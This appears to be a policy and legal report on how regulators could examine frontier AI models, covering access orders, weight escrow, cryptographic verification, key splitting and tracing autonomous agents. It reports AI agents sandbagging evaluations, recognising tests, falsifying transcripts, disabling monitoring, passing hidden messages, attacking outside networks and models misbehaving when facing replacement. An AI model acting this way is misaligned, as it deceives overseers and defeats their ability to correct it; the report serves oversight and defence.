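An order should first establish which model it covers. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to anyone and has strong hacking and biology safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is offered separately to approved organisations (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If an order named only one of them, the developer could argue that the other was not covered. The developer should also have to prove that the model being examined is the one in use, for instance by matching it to a stored copy. Otherwise the developer could supply a better-behaved version. The proof should also cover the standing instructions and tools that the developer gives the model, because these affect how it behaves.

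Having the weights lets examiners run the model themselves, so they don't have to trust a developer to pass on its real answers. The order should explicitly include the right to retrain the model, since a developer might otherwise provide a copy that examiners can run but not alter. It should also let examiners train the model on the tasks they are testing, because in the sandbagging game, training on other tasks did not bring out the hidden ability.

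None of this requires the weights to leave the developer's premises. A regulator interested only in detecting lies might even accept a connection that showed the last hidden layer and allowed thousands of queries, which would expose fewer secrets. It would be unwise to accept such limited access when testing for sandbagging, because retraining was the only method that worked consistently.

Examiners should ask for the training data and earlier checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. If a kind of misbehaviour disappeared around when the model began to recognise tests, they would have reason to doubt that training had removed it. Versions with safeguards switched off are also useful. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra without the filters that block hacking so that it could see everything the model attempted. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*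 (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI says that in its own evaluations Astra was less likely overall than one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be right, because the tests were different. An examiner would need to test the model with and without its filters to work out how much of its good behaviour depends on them.

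Charnock and colleagues note that developers have already given outside testers some checkpoints and versions without safeguards. An order to provide these would therefore require nothing technically new. The version without safeguards would need especially tight security because it would be the most useful one to steal.

Internal logs show what a model does in ordinary work, when it has less reason to suspect a test. Examiners could compare how often it misbehaves there with how often it does so in their own tests, and could build new tests from real tasks. But an agent may have edited the logs. Rein recommends treating transcripts and reasoning as untrusted, and protecting the recording systems as critical security infrastructure. So an order should also cover records that the agent could not reach, such as network logs on separate machines.

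The order also has to provide enough computing power and time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that rising computing costs were squeezing evaluators and that some were getting far less time with models before release. In the sandbagging game, 240 person-hours were not enough to sort five models correctly, even though the examiners had prepared most of their methods beforehand. Even full access is of little use if it lasts only two days. The order should set a minimum number of queries, reserve hardware for retraining, and let examiners return if they find something they don't understand.

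### What an examiner could still miss

Even an examiner with all of this could miss a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances, such as when a particular phrase or date appears. Nobody can try every possible prompt, and the weights do not include a list of triggers. In *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, who also led the sandbagging study, writes that such cases are usually much harder to catch when the model is unaware of its own bad behaviour. Such a model would have no plan to write down and perhaps no internal sign of lying for an examiner to detect. The AISI report that Taylor introduces there, based partly on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that methods for reading a model's internal activity are promising but not yet mature enough to make up for other methods becoming less effective.

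A developer that tried to deceive an examiner might also succeed. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit could provide. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither that level nor the one below it is feasible yet. Until they are, an examiner has to trust the developer on some points, such as whether it has handed over every checkpoint.

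A regulator can therefore act with some confidence when an examination reveals dangerous behaviour, but should be more careful with a clean result. It could publish the assumptions behind a clean result, including how often the model showed signs of detecting a test. Brundage and colleagues suggest that findings should lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, which can happen within days for AI systems.

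## Keeping model weights in escrow

An order to give access to a model is of little use if the developer has already retrained the model, deleted it or made it inaccessible. Escrow would reduce this problem by requiring the developer to deposit a copy of the weights in advance with a third party, which would release it only under stated conditions.

### From software to weights

Businesses have used escrow for software for decades. A company that buys a payroll program can run it, but usually doesn't get the source code that programmers need to repair or change it. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the buyer may have a program that nobody can maintain. To reassure the buyer, the supplier deposits the source code with an escrow company. The escrow contract lists the events that entitle the buyer to the code, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or failure to provide support.

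Some escrow companies now offer the same service for AI. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* describes deposits that include models, prompts, settings and passwords. The company updates each deposit daily and tests whether someone could rebuild the system from it. Codekeeper's *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI* recommends escrow as protection against events like Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026. But Anthropic's customers never had Fable's weights, so they could have deposited only their own prompts and data.

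Escrow for regulators would instead preserve evidence that neither the developer nor its AI agents could alter or delete after an incident, and the regulator could examine that evidence even if the developer refused to help. When the European Commission orders access to weights, it relies on the developer to provide them. With escrow, the developer has to cooperate only when it makes the deposit, when it may have nothing in particular to hide. If OpenAI had deposited its research model before the July tests, METR's investigators might have been able to question the model without asking OpenAI to reactivate it.

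### What a deposit would involve

An examiner cannot recreate an AI system from its weights alone. The deposit would also have to include the code that runs the model, the developer's standing instructions, the safeguards, the tools the model could use and any notes it had saved between tasks. Investigators would also have needed the test environment and its automatic scorer to repeat the July test.

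A developer would need to deposit a finished model's weights only once for each version, because they do not change, but instructions and tools can change from day to day and would need frequent updates. The first deposit would have to come early. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered OpenAI's research model, and even a deposit at the end of training might not have preserved the versions that left messages for one another during training in May. A better rule would require regular deposits during training, and another before the model first worked as an agent on the developer's network.

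A regulator could hold the escrowed weights itself, but its officials might access them without permission. A private escrow company would be more neutral, though it might struggle to keep out a foreign intelligence service. A national laboratory that guards nuclear secrets would have better security, but foreign developers might not trust it. The developer could also keep the escrowed copy on its own premises in a machine sealed by the regulator, much as nuclear inspectors seal stores of plutonium. That would avoid moving the weights, but a developer that wanted to destroy evidence could break the seal and accept the penalty.

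The law would have to list the events that allow release, such as a serious incident or a developer's refusal to obey an access order. It should let the developer argue its case to a judge before release, as the Supreme Court required for hotel registers in *Patel*. A hearing would delay the examination, but the developer could not use the delay to destroy the deposit. Release should mean permission to run the model in a particular secure facility, not delivery of the files to the regulator.

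Storing a model is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that storing a model of several terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with backups. At that price, storing a hundred versions would cost tens of thousands of dollars a year.

Running the model costs much more. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two terabytes of weights would fill 25 of them. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost $1,200 a day, or $438,000 a year. A working system would also need memory for its calculations. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost of keeping models publicly available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. A regulator could therefore afford to store every version, but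 would have to choose which ones to run.

### Checking that the deposit is the right model

A developer could deposit the wrong model, by mistake or on purpose. The regulator can check for this by comparing cryptographic hashes of the deposited file and the one in use, without bringing the two files together. A hash is a short number, typically 256 bits long, that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

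Somebody has to take the fingerprint of the model in use, and the developer has a conflict of interest. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, would give the job to the company that rents computers to the developer. If the fingerprints did not match, that company would report the mismatch and refuse to run the model. The method fails if the developer runs the model on its own hardware, as some of the largest developers can.

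*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a mathematical way to audit a model with less need for trust. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, which identifies them like a fingerprint. When an auditor asks a question about the model, the developer calculates the answer privately and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the agreed calculation on the committed weights. The proof keeps the weights secret, but not the model's architecture. Such proofs generally take far more computing power than the calculation itself, which is a serious drawback for the largest models.

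A fingerprint shows only whether two files are identical. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed version has a different fingerprint even if it behaves almost the same. They would therefore have to deposit each version they used, or the program that converts one version into another. A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the model was given the same instructions and tools, so those would need their own fingerprints.

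*Proof of retention* points out that a developer could register a file of zeros and preserve it unchanged. To rule this out, an auditor would have to run the deposited model and check that it gave the same answers as the live one. The auditor would need to control both tests, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

The same post proposes leaving the only copy with the developer, which would regularly publish a short proof that it still had the file. Such proofs typically rely on checking random blocks of the file. If 1% of the blocks were missing, checking 460 at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one missing block. The post calls this method "strictly safer than escrow" because it creates no new copies. That is true of the risk of theft, and the proofs would be useful for enforcing a duty to preserve models. But they would not give a regulator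 access, because a developer could publish them every month without ever letting anyone examine the model.

### Splitting the key

The escrow company should receive the weights encrypted, so that a thief who copied the files could not use them. But whoever held the decryption key could open the deposit alone. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, prevents this by dividing the key among several holders.

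A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which the numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again, so 11 becomes 0 and 13 becomes 2. Suppose the key is 7. A computer picks a random number, say 3, and forms the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. It gives each of three holders one point on the line:

- f(1) = 7 + 3 = 10
- f(2) = 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2
- f(3) = 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5

The computer then erases the key and the line. Any two holders can recover the key, because two points determine a line. The holders of f(1) and f(2) subtract 10 from 2 and get −8, which is 3 modulo 11. This is the slope, so they subtract 3 from 10 to move back from x = 1 to x = 0 and get the key, 7. The holders of f(2) and f(3) find the same slope from 5 − 2 = 3. They subtract it twice from 2 and get −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. The holders of f(1) and f(3) get 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11. Their points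 are two steps apart, so they halve 6 to get the slope, 3, and subtract it from 10 to get 7.

A holder who knows only that f(1) = 10 learns nothing about the key, because each of the eleven possible keys fits some slope. A key of 0 would fit a slope of 10, a key of 1 would fit a slope of 9, and so on. Real systems use numbers hundreds of bits long. To require three holders instead of two, a system replaces the line with a curve that takes three points to determine.

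A regulator, a court and an independent laboratory could each hold a share of the key to the deposited AI weights, with any two able to open the deposit. The regulator could not act alone, and the loss of one share would not make the deposit useless. The developer should not hold a share that the others need, because it could then block an examination by withholding that share. Two dishonest holders could still collude. Anyone who saw the reassembled key could also keep it, so secure hardware should reassemble, use and erase the key without showing it to anyone.

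### Examining a model without copying it

The simplest secure facility is a guarded room of computers with no outside connection. Examiners leave their phones at the door, and someone checks what they take out. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive information, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Isolation would also protect the public from the model, because a regulator that repeated the July test on a computer with an internet connection could cause a second attack.

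Some processors can create a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps data secret even from the software that runs the rest of the machine. The processor signs a statement of what code was loaded there, which outsiders can check against the manufacturer's certificates. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to run safety tests in such an area and publish proofs that tie the results to the fingerprints of the weights, the test data and the testing code. A regulator could then confirm which test was run on which model without seeing the model's weights.

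*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) applies the idea to agents. For each task, the system lists the actions the agent should need and the privacy laws that apply. A monitor checks every action against the list, blocks anything that does not match, and records what happened in a form that several regulators can verify separately. In tests on Intel and Nvidia hardware, producing the proofs added less than 1% to the running time. The tests used models whose weights were already public. The paper also excludes attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, which matters here because a developer hosting the machine might want to tamper with it, and so might a government.

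Hiding the weights from examiners also makes it harder for them to retrain a model they suspect of sandbagging. Secure hardware could let examiners send in a program that retrains the model and returns only the test results, but a dishonest examiner could write the program to hide pieces of the weights in those results. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes it as unclear whether one such method is secure against theft by auditors.

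Limiting how fast data can leave the facility would make the weights harder to steal. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so copying the weights over a connection of one million bits a second would take about 185 days. At 10,000 bits a second, which is still plenty for text, it would take about 50 years. A thief might settle for a compressed copy, but even one a tenth of the size would take about five years at the slower speed.

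An isolated room could also help to confirm which model a developer is using. *If you can't trust then verify*, another LessWrong post, describes such a room inside a data centre, with only optical data lines in and out. The inspector picks an output from the developer's records, and the developer sends in the weights and the original input. Each side then repeats the calculation on its own computers in the room. If the result differs from the recorded output, the inspector has reason to suspect that the developer supplied a different model.

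### The CFTC and trading firms' source code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American derivatives markets, met fierce opposition when it sought easier access to another valuable kind of software. In December 2015 it proposed requiring algorithmic trading firms to keep a repository of their source code, with a record of who changed the code, when and why, and to open the repository to CFTC staff on request. According to the law firm Cadwalader (2016), the staff would not have needed the commissioners' approval.

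This was not quite escrow, because the firms would have kept the code, though some critics assumed they would not. Many worried that hackers would steal it from government servers. Others doubted that officials would understand it, or pointed out that the code alone could not show why a trade had gone wrong. Supporters replied that without the code, investigators would have to reconstruct a harmful algorithm from market data.

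In November 2016 the CFTC's commissioners voted 2 to 1 to release a revised version of *Regulation Automated Trading* for comment (FIA, 2016). Under the revised version (CFTC, 2016), staff would have needed a subpoena or a "special call" to see a firm's code, and the commissioners would have had to approve either one by a vote. Firms would have kept their code for five years, along with any logs their systems normally produced. The CFTC added the logs partly because participants at a public meeting had said that logs could help explain what triggered an algorithm's behaviour.

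Giancarlo (2016), the commissioner who voted no, argued in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* that a subpoena lets the owner challenge a demand, whereas the only check on a special call would be the CFTC's own vote. To show that the government could not keep secrets, he cited the theft of 21.5 million records from the federal personnel office and the case of a former bank regulator who had taken thousands of files on two thumb drives and could not find them. He warned that foreign governments would copy the rule, and suggested reviewing code on the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection.

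Giancarlo became the CFTC's chairman in 2017, and in June 2020 the commission voted 3 to 2 to drop the plan, which it had never adopted. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the CFTC also rejected making firms hand over source code without a subpoena.

Firms objected much less to preserving their code. One investment-fund association supported a duty to keep old versions and track changes, but opposed a "repository". An escrow law that required a judge's approval before anyone opened a deposit would answer Giancarlo's main complaint. However, it would be more intrusive than the CFTC's proposal in one respect, because it would require firms to give someone a copy in advance, which the CFTC never asked them to do.

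### The Clipper chip

The United States government once tried to put encryption keys in escrow. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves. The scheme was voluntary, but the government hoped its own purchases would make the chip a standard.

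Few people wanted a phone that the government could unlock when they could get encryption without that feature. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy one. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also found a way around the escrow. Each chip sent a block of data that police would need to identify the right key, and the receiving chip tested the block with a 16-bit checksum. A false block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, so a computer could find one that passed by trial and error. The call would still be encrypted, but police couldn't use the block to identify the key. The government had largely abandoned the chip by 1996.

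Weight escrow would avoid some of these problems. It would apply to a handful of companies, which could not escape a legal duty by buying a different product. It would also preserve a model, whereas Clipper would have exposed private conversations. But Blaze's discovery is still relevant, because a developer could deposit a useless file, much as a caller could send a false block. A regulator that never tested its deposits might not find out until it needed the weights.

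### Theft, trade secrets and misuse

The best argument against escrow is that it creates another copy to steal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that releasing weights is irreversible, because anyone can then use them, "no matter how malicious or incautious" (MIRI (2024)). This warning is about deliberate release, but a leak would have the same effect. An encrypted copy on disconnected drives should be harder to steal than the copies a developer uses every day. The danger is greatest when someone decrypts it for an examination. Storing each developer's deposits at a different site would prevent one break-in from exposing every developer's weights.

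*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses escrow as a way for the United States to guarantee an international promise, warns that a party with powerful AI might be able to steal its resources back. A developer has no need to steal its own weights, but its AI agents might try to change or erase a deposit that contained evidence against them. The facility should therefore keep the drives off any network the agents can reach, and the regulator should keep the fingerprints elsewhere.

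Another possible objection is that deposits soon go out of date. This matters if the regulator wants to know whether the current model is safe, and frequent deposits would only partly solve the problem. But an examiner investigating an incident needs the version that was involved, even if it is old. The main risk in that case is that its code will no longer run on newer machines, so someone would have to test old deposits from time to time.

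Developers would probably argue that compulsory escrow takes their property for public use, so the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Amendment can protect trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research on its pesticides and objected to the agency's plans to publish some of it and use it in assessing competitors' products. The law had promised confidentiality for research submitted between 1972 and 1978, and the Court held that breaking that promise could be a taking. It found no taking for later research, because Monsanto had known the new terms when it submitted that research in return for permission to sell its products. The Court also held that Monsanto should seek compensation, not an order stopping the agency.

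An escrow law could fit that reasoning well if it announced its terms in advance, kept deposits confidential and applied to developers that sought a licence. A developer would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) in response. There the Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for crops it made them set aside, and refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for property. But unlike the growers, who lost their raisins, a developer would keep its weights and go on using them. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court indicated that health and safety inspections are generally not takings. The government would probably win if it only examined a deposit, but its case would be much weaker if it leaked the model or gave it to a competitor.

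A government might also use the weights for its own purposes. In early 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over the limits Anthropic placed on the government's use of its models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that no such conflict arises when the government controls the weights. Anyone who values those limits therefore has a reason to keep the weights away from the government. Splitting the key would help only if the holders were independent enough to refuse an improper request. In a country without independent courts, a government could order all of them to hand over their shares. Even in a democracy, a legislature could later change the conditions for release.

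### Proposals and trials

No government appears to require developers to place weights in escrow for safety examinations, and no leading developer appears to have tried it. The US Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would let officials demand weights but does not provide for escrow. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contains the closest detailed proposal, called "model locking". Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and an oversight body would hold the key. Researchers could still test the model in approved settings, but could not use it elsewhere until the body, or several parties together, agreed. Unlike escrow, model locking would give the authorities control over the developer's own copy, but it would require chips that support it.

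In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases or puts to significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons, including that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. But Anthropic holds the copies itself, and the promise gives no regulator a right to examine them. One of its retired models would suit a first trial of escrow. Its theft would do less damage than that of a current model, and examiners could test whether they can rebuild and run it without Anthropic's help.

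## Autonomous agents that evade monitoring or have no responsible operator

Access orders, inspections and escrow depend on a developer that the authorities can identify. But an AI agent may act without its developer's knowledge, work for a customer who won't cooperate, or run on machines whose operator nobody can find. No court can order the agent to answer, because the law treats it as neither a person nor a company. It can't testify under oath, pay a fine or go to jail. An order therefore has to name a person or a company, or let officials act on property, such as a server.

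The word "agent" is somewhat confusing here because in law it means a person or company that acts for another. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. The Alabama Attorney General's office used the word both ways in its subpoena to OpenAI. In one request, it asked about intrusions by any "OpenAI model or agent", and in another it asked the company to identify every "employee, officer, and agent" involved in the July incident. METR counted about 700 AI agents in the attack, but Alabama presumably wanted only people identified, because it defines "identify" as giving a name, address, telephone number and email.

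Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use "thin" identification to mean tying each action by an AI to a responsible human. They compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Its difficulty depends mostly on who runs the agent.

### An agent that evades its developer's monitors

When an agent works inside the company that made it, investigators know whom to ask. A court can order the developer to produce logs, make staff available and change how it runs its agents. Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI covers documents regardless of where they are or who prepared them, so it should include notes that agents wrote and no employee has read. It also requires OpenAI to send any relevant material it finds after answering. Without that requirement, a company could answer truthfully, later discover more of its agents' activity and not disclose it.

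A developer can hand over only what it has recorded, and its agents may have falsified some of those records or, as OpenAI reported in October, disabled the monitoring that would have produced them. An examiner therefore needs records from systems that the agents did not control. A cloud company that rents machines to the developer may have its own record of network traffic, and so may an organisation that the agents attacked. If the developer's transcripts show no activity at an hour when the cloud company recorded heavy traffic to a third party's servers, the examiner can ask the developer to explain the discrepancy. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators at OpenAI could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data, which would have made such comparisons harder. A developer that owns its data centres may have no outside host that keeps separate records.

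A court can also order the developer to stop the agent. But the developer may be unable to switch off an agent running on someone else's machines, and it can defend itself against a contempt charge by proving that it cannot comply. The developer could still be liable for the damage.

### An agent whose user won't cooperate

A customer may run an agent through a developer's service or on a rented server. The authorities can subpoena the customer, but an individual may refuse to give incriminating answers, and a company may stall. The authorities can then turn to the businesses that keep the agent running.

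| Business | What it may be able to provide | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Account details, prompts and replies; suspension of the account | It may keep no prompts, or the customer may have downloaded the model |
| Cloud host | Customer's name, login times, network addresses, a copy of the server; disconnection | The customer may have used a false name or encrypted the files |
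| Email or domain-name provider | Account holder's details and login addresses; suspension of the account | The account may belong to someone whose password the agent used |
| Payment firm | The name and bank account behind a payment; a freeze on funds | The customer may have paid with a stolen card or cryptocurrency |

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets out what American investigators need to get customers' records from communications and storage companies. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, login times, network addresses and means of payment. For stored messages and files, investigators generally need a search warrant. How the Act applies to prompts sent to an AI model remains unsettled. Investigators seeking an order can require a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again. Under a 2018 law, providers subject to American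 jurisdiction must also produce data they store abroad.

Judges can order a company to help carry out a warrant. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. Investigators could seek a similar order requiring a cloud host to copy an agent's working memory before disconnecting the agent, since switching off the machine would erase that memory. But in 2016 a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused to order Apple to unlock a drug suspect's iPhone, partly because Congress had considered such a duty and not enacted it. A judge might likewise refuse to order a developer to build a new tool for tracking agents.

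Even a cooperative user may be little help to investigators. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and works with agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, the others report that they followed the user's instructions, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. An investigator would have to collect logs from every company involved and fit them together. If one company had deleted its logs, the investigator might be unable to trace the agents' actions any further.

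### Ooki DAO: a defendant that never appeared

The CFTC, the derivatives regulator that once sought trading firms' source code, has sued an organisation with nobody formally in charge. The company bZeroX ran software for betting on cryptocurrency prices. The software worked on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many independent computers maintain). In August 2021, bZeroX transferred control of the software to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), later named Ooki DAO, whose members could vote using digital tokens. The CFTC alleged that the founders expected this to put the software beyond regulators' reach. In September 2022, bZeroX and its founders settled for $250,000, and the CFTC sued the DAO.

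The CFTC served its lawsuit through the help chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this because it was reasonably likely to give the DAO notice and had done so, according to Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022). The Block's *Federal judge orders CFTC to serve Ooki DAO founders* reports that he also ordered the CFTC to serve the two founders as token holders. Crypto groups filed briefs opposing the CFTC. Orrick decided that token holders had the keys that let them change the software and could be liable for how they used those keys, so suing the DAO was not like suing a technology.

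Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO when the CFTC sued it. Anyone who did might have become personally liable as a member, according to a lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. In its *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (June 2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the CFTC's factual allegations as true, as is usual when a defendant does not appear. The court held that the DAO was an association, which counts as a "person" under the commodities law.

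The court's *Judgment* (2023) imposed a penalty of $643,542, the maximum for three violations. It also ordered American companies that hosted the DAO's website or registered its domain name to take down the trading pages, preserve related documents and tell the CFTC about any other sites. Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) observes that closing the website could be the only way to make the trading ban effective.

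This was a modest success for an examiner, since the CFTC won a penalty and a shutdown order but the DAO itself gave no testimony. The hosts' duty to preserve documents is probably the most useful part for an AI investigation, because it does not depend on the defendant's cooperation. The decision would also help against a group whose members jointly ran an AI agent and voted on what it did, but not against an agent with no such people behind it, because Orrick held an association of people responsible, not the software.

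### An agent with no known operator

Suppose a company finds that an agent is attacking it from a rented server and several hundred home routers. The routers' owners know nothing about it. The cloud host has a customer's name and a payment record, but both are false. Investigators have nobody who could explain the agent, so they have to act on the machines.

Investigators can ask a judge for warrants to seize servers and domain names used in a crime. Police have long done this against botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets* describes a March 2026 operation against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices. Investigators seized domain names and virtual servers in the United States, while police in Canada and Germany targeted the botnets' operators. The department thanked Amazon Web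 Services, Google, Oracle and PayPal, among others, for their help. An agent that rented servers would depend on the same kinds of companies, whose terms of service usually let them cut off a customer without a court order.

Seizing servers is less effective when infected machines pass commands directly to one another. Sality, a botnet that worked this way, was ordinary malicious software that followed instructions, yet it had been active since 2003 when officials and the security company CrowdStrike disrupted it in the late summer of 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, they seized domain names in the United States, while Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against other domains. The operation also used a "sinkhole", which generally means redirecting infected machines' traffic to computers that the defenders control.

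Investigators may also need to search a computer without knowing where it is. In 2013, in *In re Warrant to Search a Target Computer at Premises Unknown*, Magistrate Judge Smith refused a warrant to install surveillance software on an unknown computer allegedly used for bank fraud. One reason was that the rules generally let judges authorise searches only in their own districts, and nobody could show that the computer was in Smith's. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) describes how the Supreme Court sent Congress an amendment to Rule 41, which governs federal search warrants. The amendment took effect in December 2016.

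Under Rule 41(b)(6) of the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, a judge in a district where activities related to a crime may have occurred can issue a warrant for a remote search outside that district in two situations. The first is when someone has used technology to conceal the computer's location. The second is when investigators are examining damage to hijacked computers in five or more districts and would otherwise have to seek a warrant in each. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant. The rule does not settle what happens if a hidden computer turns out to be abroad, where another government might treat the search as a crime.

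The FBI has used court approval to change private machines as well as search them. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade, which targeted home and office routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked to steal passwords. The FBI sent commands to routers in more than 23 states to collect evidence, undo the hackers' settings and block their way back in. It tested the commands beforehand and did not collect the owners' communications. Owners could reverse the changes, and the FBI asked internet providers to notify them. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the owners did not know in advance. In an earlier operation against another Russian botnet, the FBI copied malicious files from routers and then deleted them, according to the Justice Department.

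Copying before deleting would matter even more with an AI agent, because its instructions and notes might be the only evidence of who started it. But removing an agent from one set of machines would not remove copies elsewhere. When the FBI removed malware from the control devices of a third Russian botnet, the Justice Department warned that owners still had to take further steps to prevent reinfection.

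A remote search warrant also requires probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The provision of the hacking law that Rule 41 cites applies to people who act knowingly or intentionally, and if an agent attacked on its own initiative, perhaps nobody did. This would hardly matter early in an investigation, because a judge could reasonably suppose that a person had sent the agent. It might matter later if investigators had learned that nobody sent it but still needed access to the machines.

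An agent that runs on a large model would be easier to trace than most malicious software. Even when compressed, a trillion-parameter model needs several data-centre chips, so it could not run on a hijacked router. The agent would normally have to use a data centre or reach the model through a developer's service, and the host or developer could cut off its access. Investigators would have no such obvious place to look for an agent that used a small model on home computers.

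### Van Loon: software that nobody can own

An order against a thing can also fail because the law does not cover that thing. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of programs on Ethereum that mix users' deposits so that outsiders cannot easily trace the money. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. In 2020 its developers had held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants in which they permanently gave up their power to change or remove at least 20 of the programs. Six users sued the Treasury.

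The plaintiffs won on appeal. Judge Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, held that the sanctions law covers only property, which must be something a person can own. Nobody could own the sanctioned programs, because nobody could change or remove them or stop others from using them. The lower court had compared them to a vending machine, but Willett pointed out that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. The programs had kept running despite the sanctions. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving such technology out of reach, but said it was up to Congress to change the law.

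The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to *A Whirlwind of Change* (Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues, 2025). Although the law could not reach the software, it could still reach Roman Storm, one of the developers, and prosecutors continued their separate case against him. That August, a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations (Willkie, 2025).

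An AI agent is much more like the vending machine, because it runs on chips whose owner can switch them off and delete the files that hold its weights. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* also predicts that the decision will not apply to DAOs that keep some control over their software. *Van Loon* interpreted a sanctions law, so it does not limit search warrants. It probably matters to AI mainly when investigators follow an agent's money, since a court could not order anyone to open or freeze a program that nobody controls.

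### Making agents examinable in advance

Investigators would find agents easier to trace if each had an identifier that led to a responsible person. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release have the same fingerprint of the model's weights, so each also needs its own identifier. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes linking each identifier to the agent's model version and settings, and giving every agent a human owner who is accountable in practice.

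Identifiers could also expose people who have done nothing wrong. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which discusses a national identity system for agents in China, argues that individuals and small businesses have good reason not to reveal their legal identity to every website their agents visit. Its answer is "split knowledge", in which no single body can link an agent to its owner. This is similar to dividing the key to escrowed weights, and it has the same weakness if a government can command all the bodies involved.

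In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to know whether identifiers and related schemes would work at scale. No American or EU law appears to require them for agents in general. In July 2026 Hugging Face might have used an identifier to learn whose agents were attacking it several days before OpenAI told it. But OpenAI had not meant its agents to reach the internet, so it would have had little reason to give them identifiers for use there, and an agent breaking into a network has a reason to omit its identifier. Identifiers would have been more useful inside OpenAI, where METR had to work out which agents had done what.

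Tamper-resistant logs would probably have helped the July investigators most. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording each agent's actions, messages to other agents and intermediate results, with an identifier for each running copy. It notes that AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, already requires such logs. The EU's AI Act will require some high-risk systems to record events automatically, but the 2026 amendments delayed this until at least December 2027. The Act's research exemption might also exclude internal tests. If OpenAI had kept a log that its agents could not alter, investigators would still have had the first message board and could have checked the falsified transcripts against the log. The log might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI staff had seen some of the agents' messages in May without understanding them.

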